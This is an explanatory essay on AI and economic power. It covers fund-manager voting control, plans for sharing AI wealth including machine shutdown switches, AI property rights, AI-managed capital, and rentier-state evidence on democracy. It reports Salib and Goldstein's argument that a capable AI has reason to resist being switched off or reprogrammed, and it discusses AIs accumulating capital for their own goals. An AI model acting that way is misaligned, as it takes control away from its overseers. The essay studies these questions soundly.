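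Most people who own stock hold it through a fund manager. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, and the firm that runs the fund usually casts the votes. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that three such firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about 25% of the votes in large US companies, and that this could reach 40% within two decades. The savers who invest in the funds receive the gains and bear the losses. Some managers have begun to let savers choose between a few general voting policies, but this gives them much less control than voting on a particular company's board.

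In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the oil company's board because the large index fund managers supported some or all of its candidates. Shareholders can therefore still overrule a company's managers, but this result depended on the judgment of a few fund managers and hardly at all on the views of the millions of people invested in their funds.

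The broadest attempt to map control is *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011) by Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston. They traced who owned shares in 43,060 multinational companies, who owned shares in those owners, and so on. Then they estimated how much company value each shareholder could control, giving more weight to stakes large enough to win votes. They found that 737 shareholders had 80% of the control over the value of these companies. A tightly connected group of 147 companies, most of them financial, had nearly 40%, and largely controlled one another. The top shareholders had about ten times as much control as expected from their wealth.

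This result is better read as a measure of potential control. Many of the 147 firms were fund managers and banks that held shares for clients, competed with one another and rarely voted as a bloc. Lehman Brothers, which ranked near the top in the 2007 data, went bankrupt in 2008. Still, control was so much more concentrated than wealth that even a much weaker version of the result would mean that ownership figures understate how concentrated control is.

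### Giving people capital, or only its income

If ownership and control can differ this much, then plans for sharing the wealth from AI can deliver the same income and very different amounts of power. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines that would produce most income, from least to most:

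| Arrangement | What people receive | How they can influence companies |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners of machines choose to give | They can't |
| Universal basic income | A regular payment from the state | By electing officials who tax and regulate companies in their country |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from shares the state owns | Also through the state's votes as a shareholder, wherever the company moves |
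| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | By voting their shares, with no state in between |
| Universal basic capital with shutdown devices | Machines of their own, each fitted with a switch | By redirecting, stopping or even destroying the machines |

These five arrangements would be hard to tell apart in economic statistics. Each could pay everyone $50,000 a year, and in all five the labor share would be zero and total human ownership would be 100%. The household ownership share would be higher under universal basic capital than under a sovereign wealth fund, but it would not show whether households' shares came with votes.

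Trammell and Ho caution that control has more than one dimension and that the order in the middle of the table can change. A democratic government that used its fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than they would have as separate shareholders. If 250 million citizens held equal stakes and voted independently, a single investor with a few percent would nearly always get its way. A fund combines the citizens' votes into one block, but whoever runs the fund decides how to cast them.

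People may also not keep shares for long if they can sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed, while company managers and a few wealthy buyers gained control of the companies. Trammell and Ho mention restrictions on selling as one possible feature of universal basic capital. Such restrictions would slow the return to concentrated ownership that Trammell and Patel predict, but they would also prevent people from selling their shares in an emergency.

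A government could instead give everyone cash and let those who value control buy voting shares. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why this might not be enough. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widely spread control might also protect those who don't have it, as the American founders believed widespread gun ownership protected the owners' neighbors. And a large fund can invest and vote more cheaply than millions of individuals. They also think the worry behind the ranking may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support the old, the disabled and the destitute, whose work is not considered very valuable.

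Shutdown devices, unlike everything above them in the table, do not need a company to count votes or a court to enforce them. They would give people without jobs something like the power to strike. Suppose machines do all the work and citizens' switches cover 30% of them. If everyone used their switch, output would fall by 30%, and the citizens would lose the income from their own machines during the shutdown. One person's switch would matter about as little as one worker's absence, so people would still have to act together. The remaining 70% of machines could also build replacements. If the stock of working machines grew by 18% a year, the rate at which output eventually grows in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it would return to its old size in a little over two years. A second shutdown would then do less damage than the first, unless people also received switches for the new machines.

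## How much capital do AI systems hold or manage?

Shutdown switches, sovereign wealth funds and shares for every citizen all depend on people or their institutions owning the machines, as they have so far. US law gives AI systems no property rights, and the best-documented case of an AI with assets of its own involves about $9 million in cryptocurrency. AI systems help to manage far more than that, but nobody publishes a total, and the largest figures mostly cover money that an AI only advises on.

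### What the law allows

Under current US law, AI systems are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes them as the property of the companies that create them. If an AI agent earns $100, the money belongs to the person or company that runs the agent.

Several states have passed laws to keep AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Its sponsor had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since enacted bans, and lawmakers in 12 states have introduced such bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according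 to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from owning property and from leading a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill had not left committee by April 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*).

The enacted bans have little immediate effect because AI systems had no property rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognizing such rights later. AI Frontiers also points out that the bans do not address whether software may run a company, which is itself a legal person.

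### Possession without title

A cryptocurrency network carries out any transfer signed with a wallet's private key, a long secret number, without checking who owns the wallet. Software that can use the key can therefore spend the money as easily as a person can.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey that posts on the social network X, is the best-known example. The BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin in 2024, which he called a no-strings-attached grant. Admirers then sent it tokens of GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency it had promoted. Arkham (2024), a firm that tracks cryptocurrency wallets, valued its holdings at about $656,000 on October 15, 2024. Soon afterwards Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, put them at $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens. The GOAT holding had more than doubled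 in value, mainly because the price rose. A large sale could also have crashed the market, so the tokens could not have been sold for the full $9.4 million.

Truth Terminal probably didn't hold even this much, since it seems to have had neither legal title to the assets nor sole possession of them. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* calls it semi-autonomous and describes Ayrey as having an approving role. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without a huge tax bill for Ayrey, a problem that arises only if the law treats Ayrey as the owner.

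It is technically possible for an AI system to have sole possession of money. In October 2024, developers at Nous Research and Flashbots ran a bot inside sealed hardware. The bot generated its own passwords and wallet key, so its makers could not use its accounts until a timer ran out. But whoever supplies the electricity can still turn such a bot off, and in practice the money would then belong to nobody.

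### Companies with an AI in charge

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna chooses and orders the goods, sets prices and hires employees, but it doesn't own any of the goods. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes the shop as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage.

An AI can't be a director of a Delaware corporation because directors there must be natural persons, according to a footnote in *How to Count AIs*. Limited liability companies have looser rules. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set one up, write an operating agreement that ties the company's actions to an AI's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. If courts accepted this arrangement, an AI would in effect hold property under existing law, but other lawyers doubt that courts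 would accept it.

Delaware is considering a bill to create a new legal form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would put an AI agent in charge of the company and give the whole ownership interest to a single member, either a person or an organization. Either the agent or the member could decide to pay out profits, as long as enough capital remained. The member could read all the company's records, change the agent's training and dissolve the company at any time, and would then receive whatever was left after the company paid its debts. Bayern's route would not work for an AIC, because an AIC without a member would have to dissolve.

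*Delaware AIC* (Stan 2026) describes the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity that can own property. But the entity would itself be owned by its member, so official statistics would show no AI-held capital.

On paper, the member has more control than most shareholders but less reason to use it, because the draft protects the member from the company's debts if the company has enough capital. The protection doesn't cover fraud, willful lawbreaking or business outside the company's stated purpose. The law professor Andrew Baker considers it too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank warns that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can split one business among many of them, each with few assets at risk, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca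 on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Delaware would limit this at first by approving each test separately during a 30-month trial.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, reply that if AI-run businesses cannot operate legally, they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Both have a stake in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies, and Nay's firm leads the industry side. But they have a point, since a registered company with a named member and a log of its actions is much easier to trace than a cryptocurrency wallet.

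Hoel and Aguirre (2026) object in *The Rights Monster* that the AIC would in practice give an AI the rights of a corporation, and that almost any such rights lead toward human disempowerment. They want the law to require natural persons to control AI systems. The Delaware draft would give a person or an organization the right to intervene, but would not require anyone to watch the AI closely enough to know when to do so.

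### Proposals to let AI systems own things

The "A-corp" proposed in *How to Count AIs* resembles Delaware's AIC. Identifiable people must own it, AI systems run it, and only an AI with access to its digital certificate can act in its name. Unlike the AIC, it is meant to give AI systems something to lose, so that fines and lawsuits can deter them. An AI needs money, energy and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold them. AI managers would therefore guard its assets and share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that did this badly would run out of computing power and disappear.

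This is hard to reconcile with human ownership. If the owners could withdraw the A-corp's assets whenever they liked, its AI managers would have little reason to protect those assets. If the owners could not, the company's resources would serve goals other than theirs. Accountants would attribute the assets to the human owners in both cases.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property outright. They argue that a company has reason to switch off or reprogram a highly capable AI whose goals differ from its own, and that the AI has reason to resist, so each side does best by defeating the other first. Giving the AI the right to make contracts would let the two sides trade instead. People might, for example, pay an AI in computing power for curing a disease, and the prospect of many more such trades would make peace worth more than victory. The AI would also need property rights,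 because otherwise it could not keep what it was paid.

Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, makes a different case in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi would let AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own stocks, bonds and land, but thinks that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 do not yet qualify. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on people and AI systems having something to trade, and they expect human work to stay useful for longer than many people think. Assadi's proposal allows for a world where people have no jobs and live entirely on what they own, provided that AI systems respect human property.

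These proposals would have very different effects on ownership statistics. Take a data center worth 100 that an AI runs from day to day:

| Arrangement | Who owns the data center | Recorded as AI-held |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The company, which belongs to its shareholders | 0 |
| Delaware's AIC | The AIC, which belongs to its member | 0 |
| A-corp | The A-corp, which belongs to people | 0 |
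| Property rights for AI systems | The AI itself, if it has bought the data center | 100 |

The total human share of ownership could fall only if AI systems had full property rights. Even then, it would not show how much human-owned capital AI systems ran.

Full rights for AI systems would also change what counts as an asset. Assadi says people would no longer own AI systems, just as nobody now owns slaves, though they could still own the companies that make them. AI systems would then disappear from companies' balance sheets, so measured wealth would drop even though all the machines were still running.

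The labor share would also become ambiguous if AI systems earned wages. Suppose total income is 1,000, of which 100 goes to human workers, 500 to AI systems as wages and 400 to the owners of assets. The labor share is 60% if statisticians count AI wages as labor income and 10% if they do not.

Figures on the concentration of wealth would be even less reliable. An AI that owned $100 might copy itself and split the money among a hundred copies, $1 each. Wealth would look more evenly spread, but AIs with the same goals would still control all of it.

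### How much do AI systems manage?

A fund that uses a chatbot to summarize company reports and a fund that lets software trade unsupervised can both claim to manage money with AI, so it helps to ask who makes the decisions. Sometimes the AI advises and a person decides, sometimes the AI makes decisions that a person can realistically reverse, and sometimes nobody reviews what the AI does.

The largest recent figure comes from shareholder voting. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, had stopped using outside advisers on how to vote its US shares. It replaced them with its own AI platform, which analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations, but portfolio managers still decide how to vote.

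In July 2024 the hedge fund firm Bridgewater opened a fund with almost $2 billion. Machine learning makes most of the fund's investment decisions, while people oversee risk, data and the execution of trades. In corporate purchasing, Walmart let software from Pactum AI negotiate with 89 suppliers in a 2021 pilot. The software reached agreement with 64% of them, within limits that Walmart's buyers had set.

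AI agents with budgets of their own have handled much smaller sums. DXRG, a company that runs AI trading experiments, announced in February 2026 that more than 1,500 traders had given its agents $6.1 million. The agents trade using strategies that the traders write. In autumn 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help, and four of them lost money. Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop for about a month in 2025, and the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

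| Case | Money involved | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's share votes | Part of more than $7 trillion | People, with advice from AI |
| Bridgewater's machine-learning fund | Almost $2 billion at launch | AI, with people who can step in |
| DXRG's trading agents | $6.1 million | AI, following strategies that people write |
| Nof1's trading contest | $60,000 | AI, with nobody reviewing its trades |

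In these examples, the sums are much smaller where people give up more control. That is reassuring, but the examples are few and probably biased. Companies like to publicize AI that advises them and experiments that attract attention, but they have less reason to disclose the routine decisions that software makes in huge numbers and nobody checks.

Computer programs place most of the orders on US stock exchanges, far too quickly for anyone to approve each one. But a large AI share of trading does not imply a large AI share of capital, because a firm can trade the same $1 million many times a day and own little at the close.

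### Why neither count measures lost control

Suppose that AI has some role in managing 240 of the 400 in productive assets in the small economy. It advises on 200, makes reversible decisions about 36 and acts without any review on 4. It would be true both that people manage 60% of the country's capital with AI and that AI systems legally hold none of it. People have clearly lost control of only the 4, or 1% of the capital.

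The larger number overstates the loss of human control because it counts advice as decisions. The consultancy Gartner, for instance, predicted in 2025 that more than $15 trillion of purchases between businesses would pass through AI agents by 2028. Even if this happens, many of those agents may only be filling in orders that a person has already decided on. Under a payment standard that Google published in September 2025, the same product can give a shopper more or less control. The shopper can approve the final basket, or set conditions such as a maximum price in advance and let the agent buy later.

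Legal title understates the loss of human control because it stays the same however little the owner decides. The right to reverse a decision is useful only to someone who notices the mistake, understands it and has time to act. If an AI makes 20,000 trades a day and four employees can each examine 200, they can review only 4% of the trades. In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty trading software, which was not AI. Knight owned the software and had the right to turn it off at any moment, but its staff did not work out what was wrong in time.

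Humans may not fully control even the 200 on which AI only advises. A manager who follows every recommendation keeps the right to decide but hardly uses it. Zucca's warning that many AI entities may run on the same model also applies to advisers. If funds with a quarter of a company's votes all relied on one model, a single flaw in it could swing a board election even though a person had approved every vote.

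It also matters whose control is being measured. When someone moves savings from a human fund manager to an AI, the owner may have almost no say, just as before, but one fewer person now makes decisions about the economy. Ownership statistics would not show this change, and a survey asking owners whether they felt in control might not either.

### From 1% to half

If AI systems could own assets and keep what they earned, even a small share might grow large. Suppose they own 1% of all capital and their holdings grow 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. With continuous compounding,

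AI-held capital ÷ other capital = (1 ÷ 99) × e^(0.10 × years)

AI systems own half of all capital when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(99) ÷ 0.10, or about 46 years. After 23 years they would still have only about 9%, so the statistics would look fairly harmless for most of that time. The result is very sensitive to the difference in growth rates:

| How much faster AI-held capital grows | Years from 0.01% to half | Years from 1% to half |
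|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 461 | 230 |
| 5 points a year | 184 | 92 |
| 10 points a year | 92 | 46 |
| 50 points a year | 18 | 9 |

AI systems' capital could grow 10 percentage points a year faster than people's even if both earned the same return. If all capital returned 10% a year, this would happen if people spent their whole return and AI systems reinvested all of theirs. If the AI systems spent 40% of their return on their own goals, the difference would shrink to 6 points and they would take 77 years to reach a half share. Taxes, lawsuits and falling returns would slow them further. AI systems also lost money in the 2025 experiments, so a high return is not guaranteed, although those losses are weak evidence about newer models.

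Starting at 1% is also a big assumption. Truth Terminal's $9.4 million would be about one part in 22 million of the $202.8 trillion in assets that US households and nonprofits held in late 2025. If it grew 10 percentage points a year faster than those assets, it would take about 123 years to reach 1% of the total. AI-held capital is unlikely to become important just because a few wallets grow. That would take a change in the law, large transfers from people, or AI systems that earned a great deal of new wealth and kept it.

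The capital that AI systems manage can grow much faster than the capital they hold, because owners can delegate management without giving up ownership. JPMorgan changed how it uses advice on its votes with a single decision, and a company could hand its purchasing to an AI just as quickly.

### When an AI spends

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), Korinek described people and AI systems in the same terms, as entities that supply work, use up scarce resources and pursue goals. Resources that AI systems absorb are unavailable to people, unless the systems also increase the total. Korinek argued that AI systems could gain control of resources both within and outside the system of property rights. In the extreme case, they would produce and use everything, and the economy could keep growing without any human customers, contrary to the common view that companies will always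 need people with money to buy what they make.

When an AI spends money on goals of its own, the spending is consumption in the economic sense, like a person's spending on a holiday. National accountants would not record it as consumption, because in their system only households, governments and nonprofit institutions consume. They count whatever a company buys as either an investment or a cost of production.

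Suppose that an AI-run company sells goods for 100. It spends 30 on supplies and 20 on renting computers for projects that matter only to the AI. Accountants would subtract both costs and record that the company added 50 to GDP. If they counted the AI as a consumer, they would record that the company added 70, of which the AI consumed 20. If the company bought the computers instead of renting them, the 20 would be recorded as investment and would seem likely to make the economy richer in the future.

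When an employee drives a company car on holiday, accountants count the private use as part of the employee's pay. To do the same for an AI, they would have to know which computing jobs served the business and which served the AI, but the company's invoices would look the same for both.

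## Do governments still serve people whose work they do not need?

Governments decide what AI systems may own and would have to run most schemes for sharing the income from AI. People without jobs or much property would therefore depend on whether those in power had a reason to help them. Many scholars argue that rulers give rights and services mainly to people whose work, taxes or military service they need. If that were their only reason, AI that replaced workers and soldiers would leave most people with nothing to offer rulers in return.

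### Why rulers have shared power

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly traced many of the rights of European citizens to war. Kings needed money and men for their armies. Where merchants could hide or move their wealth, kings had to bargain for taxes and often had to accept a parliament in return. When armies came to include much of the male population, ordinary people gained bargaining power too.

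The Russian empire needed soldiers too, but it gave its serfs no say in government, because it could conscript them for up to 25 years.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that rulers gave poor people the vote because promising them money would not have been enough to prevent a revolt. People didn't trust rulers to keep paying once the threat of revolt had passed. The vote lets people set taxes every year, including years when they can't revolt.

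Suppose people would get 20 a year from a revolt, after subtracting the damage, and 25 a year from having the vote. Rulers who keep power can afford to pay them 50 in any year, but pay only when people could revolt.

| How often people could revolt | Average yearly payment without the vote | How rulers can avoid a revolt |
|---|---|---|
| Every other year | 25 | Pay when people could revolt |
| One year in ten | 5 | Give people the vote |
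| Never | 0 | Do nothing |

People can therefore gain more power from a rare threat than from a constant one. Imperial Germany had Europe's largest socialist party. It introduced public pensions in 1889, partly to weaken the socialists, but its elected parliament could not choose the government. If AI made revolt impossible, rulers in this example would have no reason to pay people or give them the vote. Whether they could take away a vote that people already had is a separate question. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson argued that elites are more tempted to stage coups when voters want to tax them heavily.

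The history of voting rights fits this theory fairly well. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied Europe between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighboring countries, since unrest at home might result from the government's own reforms. Countries were more likely to extend the vote after these events. War also seemed to prompt reform, while economic development explained little. But news of a foreign revolution can change people's ideas about fairness as well as frighten rulers. And New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without facing a revolution.

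Military service had a clearer effect on taxes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) compares countries that raised mass armies in the First World War with countries that did not. Taxes on the highest incomes rose much more in the countries that mobilized. The top US rate, for example, rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage found much less evidence that universal suffrage alone raised these taxes. They argue that conscription made people think it fair to tax the rich more heavily, since the state was already requiring poor men to risk their lives.

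The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, which gives a partial test of what happens when a government no longer needs most people to fight. The top income tax rate has since fallen from 70% to 37%, which fits Scheve and Stasavage's argument, though there were other reasons for the cuts. But nobody lost the vote because the draft ended, and the government now spends more on the old and the sick. Americans could still withhold their work, however, so the end of the draft doesn't show what happens when a government stops needing workers too.

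### Applying the theory to AI

*Is Democracy a Fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) extends Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning to automation. Industrialization gave elites less to fear from voters. A car factory is harder to divide than a landed estate, its owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere, and they profit from a workforce educated at public expense. Industrialization also made it more dangerous for elites to refuse reform, because workers lived close together in cities, served in mass armies and could disrupt long supply chains.

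Full automation would reverse these changes. Strikes would cost owners nothing, and machines might suppress protests more effectively than police do. Voters who lived on welfare payments would probably demand more redistribution, while owners would no longer benefit from educating them. Garfinkel therefore suggests that democracy may flourish only between industrialization and widespread automation. Garfinkel estimates about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years.

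That forecast also relies on how rare democracy was during the first 5,000 years of states. A reader replied that nobody had counted how often social trends that have lasted two centuries continue. Those 5,000 years also include almost no rich, mostly literate societies, so they are weak evidence about whether such a society would give up democracy.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organizations look after people for two reasons: people bring them taxes or profits, and people can affect whether they stay in power. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose the first reason. Educating children, for instance, would no longer increase its revenue, even if parents still wanted human teachers. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with abundant oil or minerals to have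 slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken governments' reasons to serve their people more than oil does. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and they know the oil may run out. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

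This argument is stronger for autocracies than for democracies. Elected politicians need votes whether the government's money comes from wages or from AI companies, and they could win votes by spending AI revenue on schools. Without the financial motive to serve people, they would still have the electoral one, as long as elections still decided who governed.

### What oil did to democracy

Rentier states, which live mainly on resource income or other outside revenue instead of taxes on their people's work, offer a way to test the argument. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to test whether fuel exports, as a percentage of GDP, predicted how democratic a state was five years later, on a scale from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The test controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score.

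Each percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995, with fuel exports of around 45% of GDP, would therefore score about 1.5 points lower. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to them, while mines and oil wells employ few people and much of their income goes to the state.

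Oil did the most harm in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people discovered a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year. Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if average income was $800 a year before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

The evidence on why oil had this effect is weaker. If governments with oil escape accountability because they do not need to tax people, then controlling for taxes should remove much of oil's effect. It removed only 17%. Controlling for government spending removed 7%, and controlling for military spending 6%. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubted that the tax argument applied to the Middle East at all, because heavy taxes there had provoked revolts but no demands for democracy.

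Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Comparisons between countries can mislead because an oil-rich country may be autocratic for reasons that have nothing to do with oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later compared countries with themselves using data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. They judged that 45 of the 53 states that relied on resources had benefited or been unaffected.

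Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that we can learn little about oil from most of those two centuries. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalized the industry or negotiated better contracts, and the money began to reach rulers.

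The timing supports this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500 of oil per person. The post-1980 effect holds even when Andersen and Ross compare each country with itself over time. They also point out that oil may have held back democracy even in oil states that became more democratic, because states without oil made much more progress over the same period.

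Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on any of three measures of democracy. The change around 1980 is still reasonable evidence that oil money helps autocrats stay in power once they receive it. But these studies provide less evidence about whether an established democracy would collapse. Venezuela's elected governments relied on oil money for four decades before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled its democracy. This shows that such a collapse can happen, but not that oil was the cause.

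Oil gives a government extra revenue and leaves people's wages available to tax, whereas AI that replaced workers would remove those wages. A government could become poorer if the profits from AI went to companies it could not tax, much as foreign oil companies once kept most of the profits from other countries' oil. It might then have no need for workers and too little money to support them.

### Norway and the Gulf

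Norway became rich on oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine note that Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but highly democratic states did not. Norway is good evidence that democratic institutions can control a sudden fortune. It is weaker evidence that they can survive when people's work is no longer needed, because most of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country's companies, hospitals and army would stop without Norwegians.

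Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently autocrats can use similar oil wealth. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and that both still had a ruler who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and most people still lived in extreme poverty.

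Their explanation is that Oman's rulers faced a mass rebellion whose leaders wanted to overthrow them. Welfare could win supporters away from the rebellion, and oil let the government pay for both welfare and soldiers. They then tested this idea across countries. In the 15 years after such a threat began, secondary school enrollment in oil-rich states was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich states that faced no such threat. Movements that wanted independence for one region did not have this effect, because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own state. States without oil also did not expand welfare in response to threats of overthrow.

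The Omani government provided schools and hospitals without needing much of its people's work or taxes. But Eibl and Hertog explain that rulers prefer to offer welfare because it lets them keep control of policy. In Bales's terms, Omanis were still disenfranchised, though they were not incapacitated.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer to not needing their citizens' work. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of residents and do most of the work outside government. Citizens receive secure public jobs, free health care and other benefits, while the foreigners who build and clean the cities have few political rights and can lose their right to stay. Both governments treat citizens much better than foreigners, even though their economies need the foreigners' work and could largely do without the citizens'.

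This is strong evidence against the idea that governments reward people in proportion to their usefulness. Each migrant is easy to replace and send home, while citizens have family ties to officials and nowhere else to go if they become angry. Citizens also hold many posts in the army, police and ministries, so their rulers need their loyalty even where they don't need their labor. If AI took over those posts, citizens would lose that protection.

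Events in 2011 suggest how much it matters who staffs the security forces. As protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced more than $100 billion of new spending. Bahrain, which had less oil money and had recruited many foreigners into its security forces, crushed a large uprising with the help of troops from its neighbors. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government cannot safely do too much harm to the population its soldiers come from. That limit is weaker when the soldiers are foreign, and automated forces could remove it.

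Gulf rulers have since reduced some benefits. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes Jim Krane's research on how rulers cut subsidies and raised taxes, contrary to what scholars expected from theories of the rentier state. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without creating an elected parliament. Rulers can therefore cut even the benefits that protect them when money is short, and new taxes do not automatically bring representation.

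### People who already do not work

Rich democracies spend a great deal on people who do not work. Public pensions cost OECD countries about 8% of GDP on average, and support for disabled and sick people costs about another 2%. Trammell and Ho see these transfers as a reason for hope. They compare the tax system to a game among rich people in which all the players help punish anyone who cheats. This system can last even if the rich do not need the people who receive the money, but a shock or a new agreement among the rich could end it.

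One objection is that pensioners have other kinds of power, such as the vote. In the 2020 US election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. But votes cannot fully explain why governments pay pensions, because dictatorships pay them too. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies spent about as much on pensions as other states, after allowing for income and the age of the population.

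Working relatives may explain some of this. Pensions spare workers the cost of supporting their parents, and workers expect to grow old themselves, so a dictator who needs their work has a reason to pay pensions. In China, where pensioners cannot vote out the government, retired urban employees receive more than ten times as much as the typical rural pensioner, who gets about $30 a month. Part of the gap exists because urban employees paid in more, but it also fits the idea that pensions depend on how useful or well organized people were when they worked.

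Rich democracies care for people with severe lifelong disabilities who have no family, cannot vote in practice and have never worked. The best explanation is that many voters and officials think they should, which is evidence that governments can serve people who have no leverage. But Nazi propaganda presented disabled people as a burden on the economy, and the regime murdered more than 200,000 of them. Their economic value had hardly changed, so their treatment depended on who governed and what those in power believed.

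All these recipients also live in countries that still need most adults to work. If AI did everything, there would be no workers to demand good treatment for their parents or insurance for themselves. But supporting people could take a much smaller share of output. If the small economy described earlier grew from 100 to 1,000, replacing all 60 that its workers used to earn would take 6% of output, a smaller share than rich countries now spend on pensions.

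Trammell and Patel also argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to limit taxes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind countries that didn't. Even without that pressure, today's transfers mainly show what voters do with power while they have it, and don't show that people would keep the vote after governments stopped needing them.

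### Power through disruption

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if work lost its value. In their view, people can have power because they can disrupt an economy, as well as because it needs them. They compare this power to physical fitness. Work used to keep people fit without their trying, and when it no longer did, some people started going to the gym. Societies could likewise try to preserve, on purpose, the widely shared power that work used to provide. People would need enough power to demand a say in laws and the use of resources, but not enough to bring down the system.

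Oman supports part of this idea, since the rebels won better treatment for the population by threatening the government, not by withholding valuable work. On Mohseni's account, the harm they could do made up for the government's lack of dependence on them. But the rebels were organized, and Eibl and Hertog expect brief protests to achieve much less. A threat can win concessions only if those who make it can also promise to stop, which thousands of people acting separately could not do.

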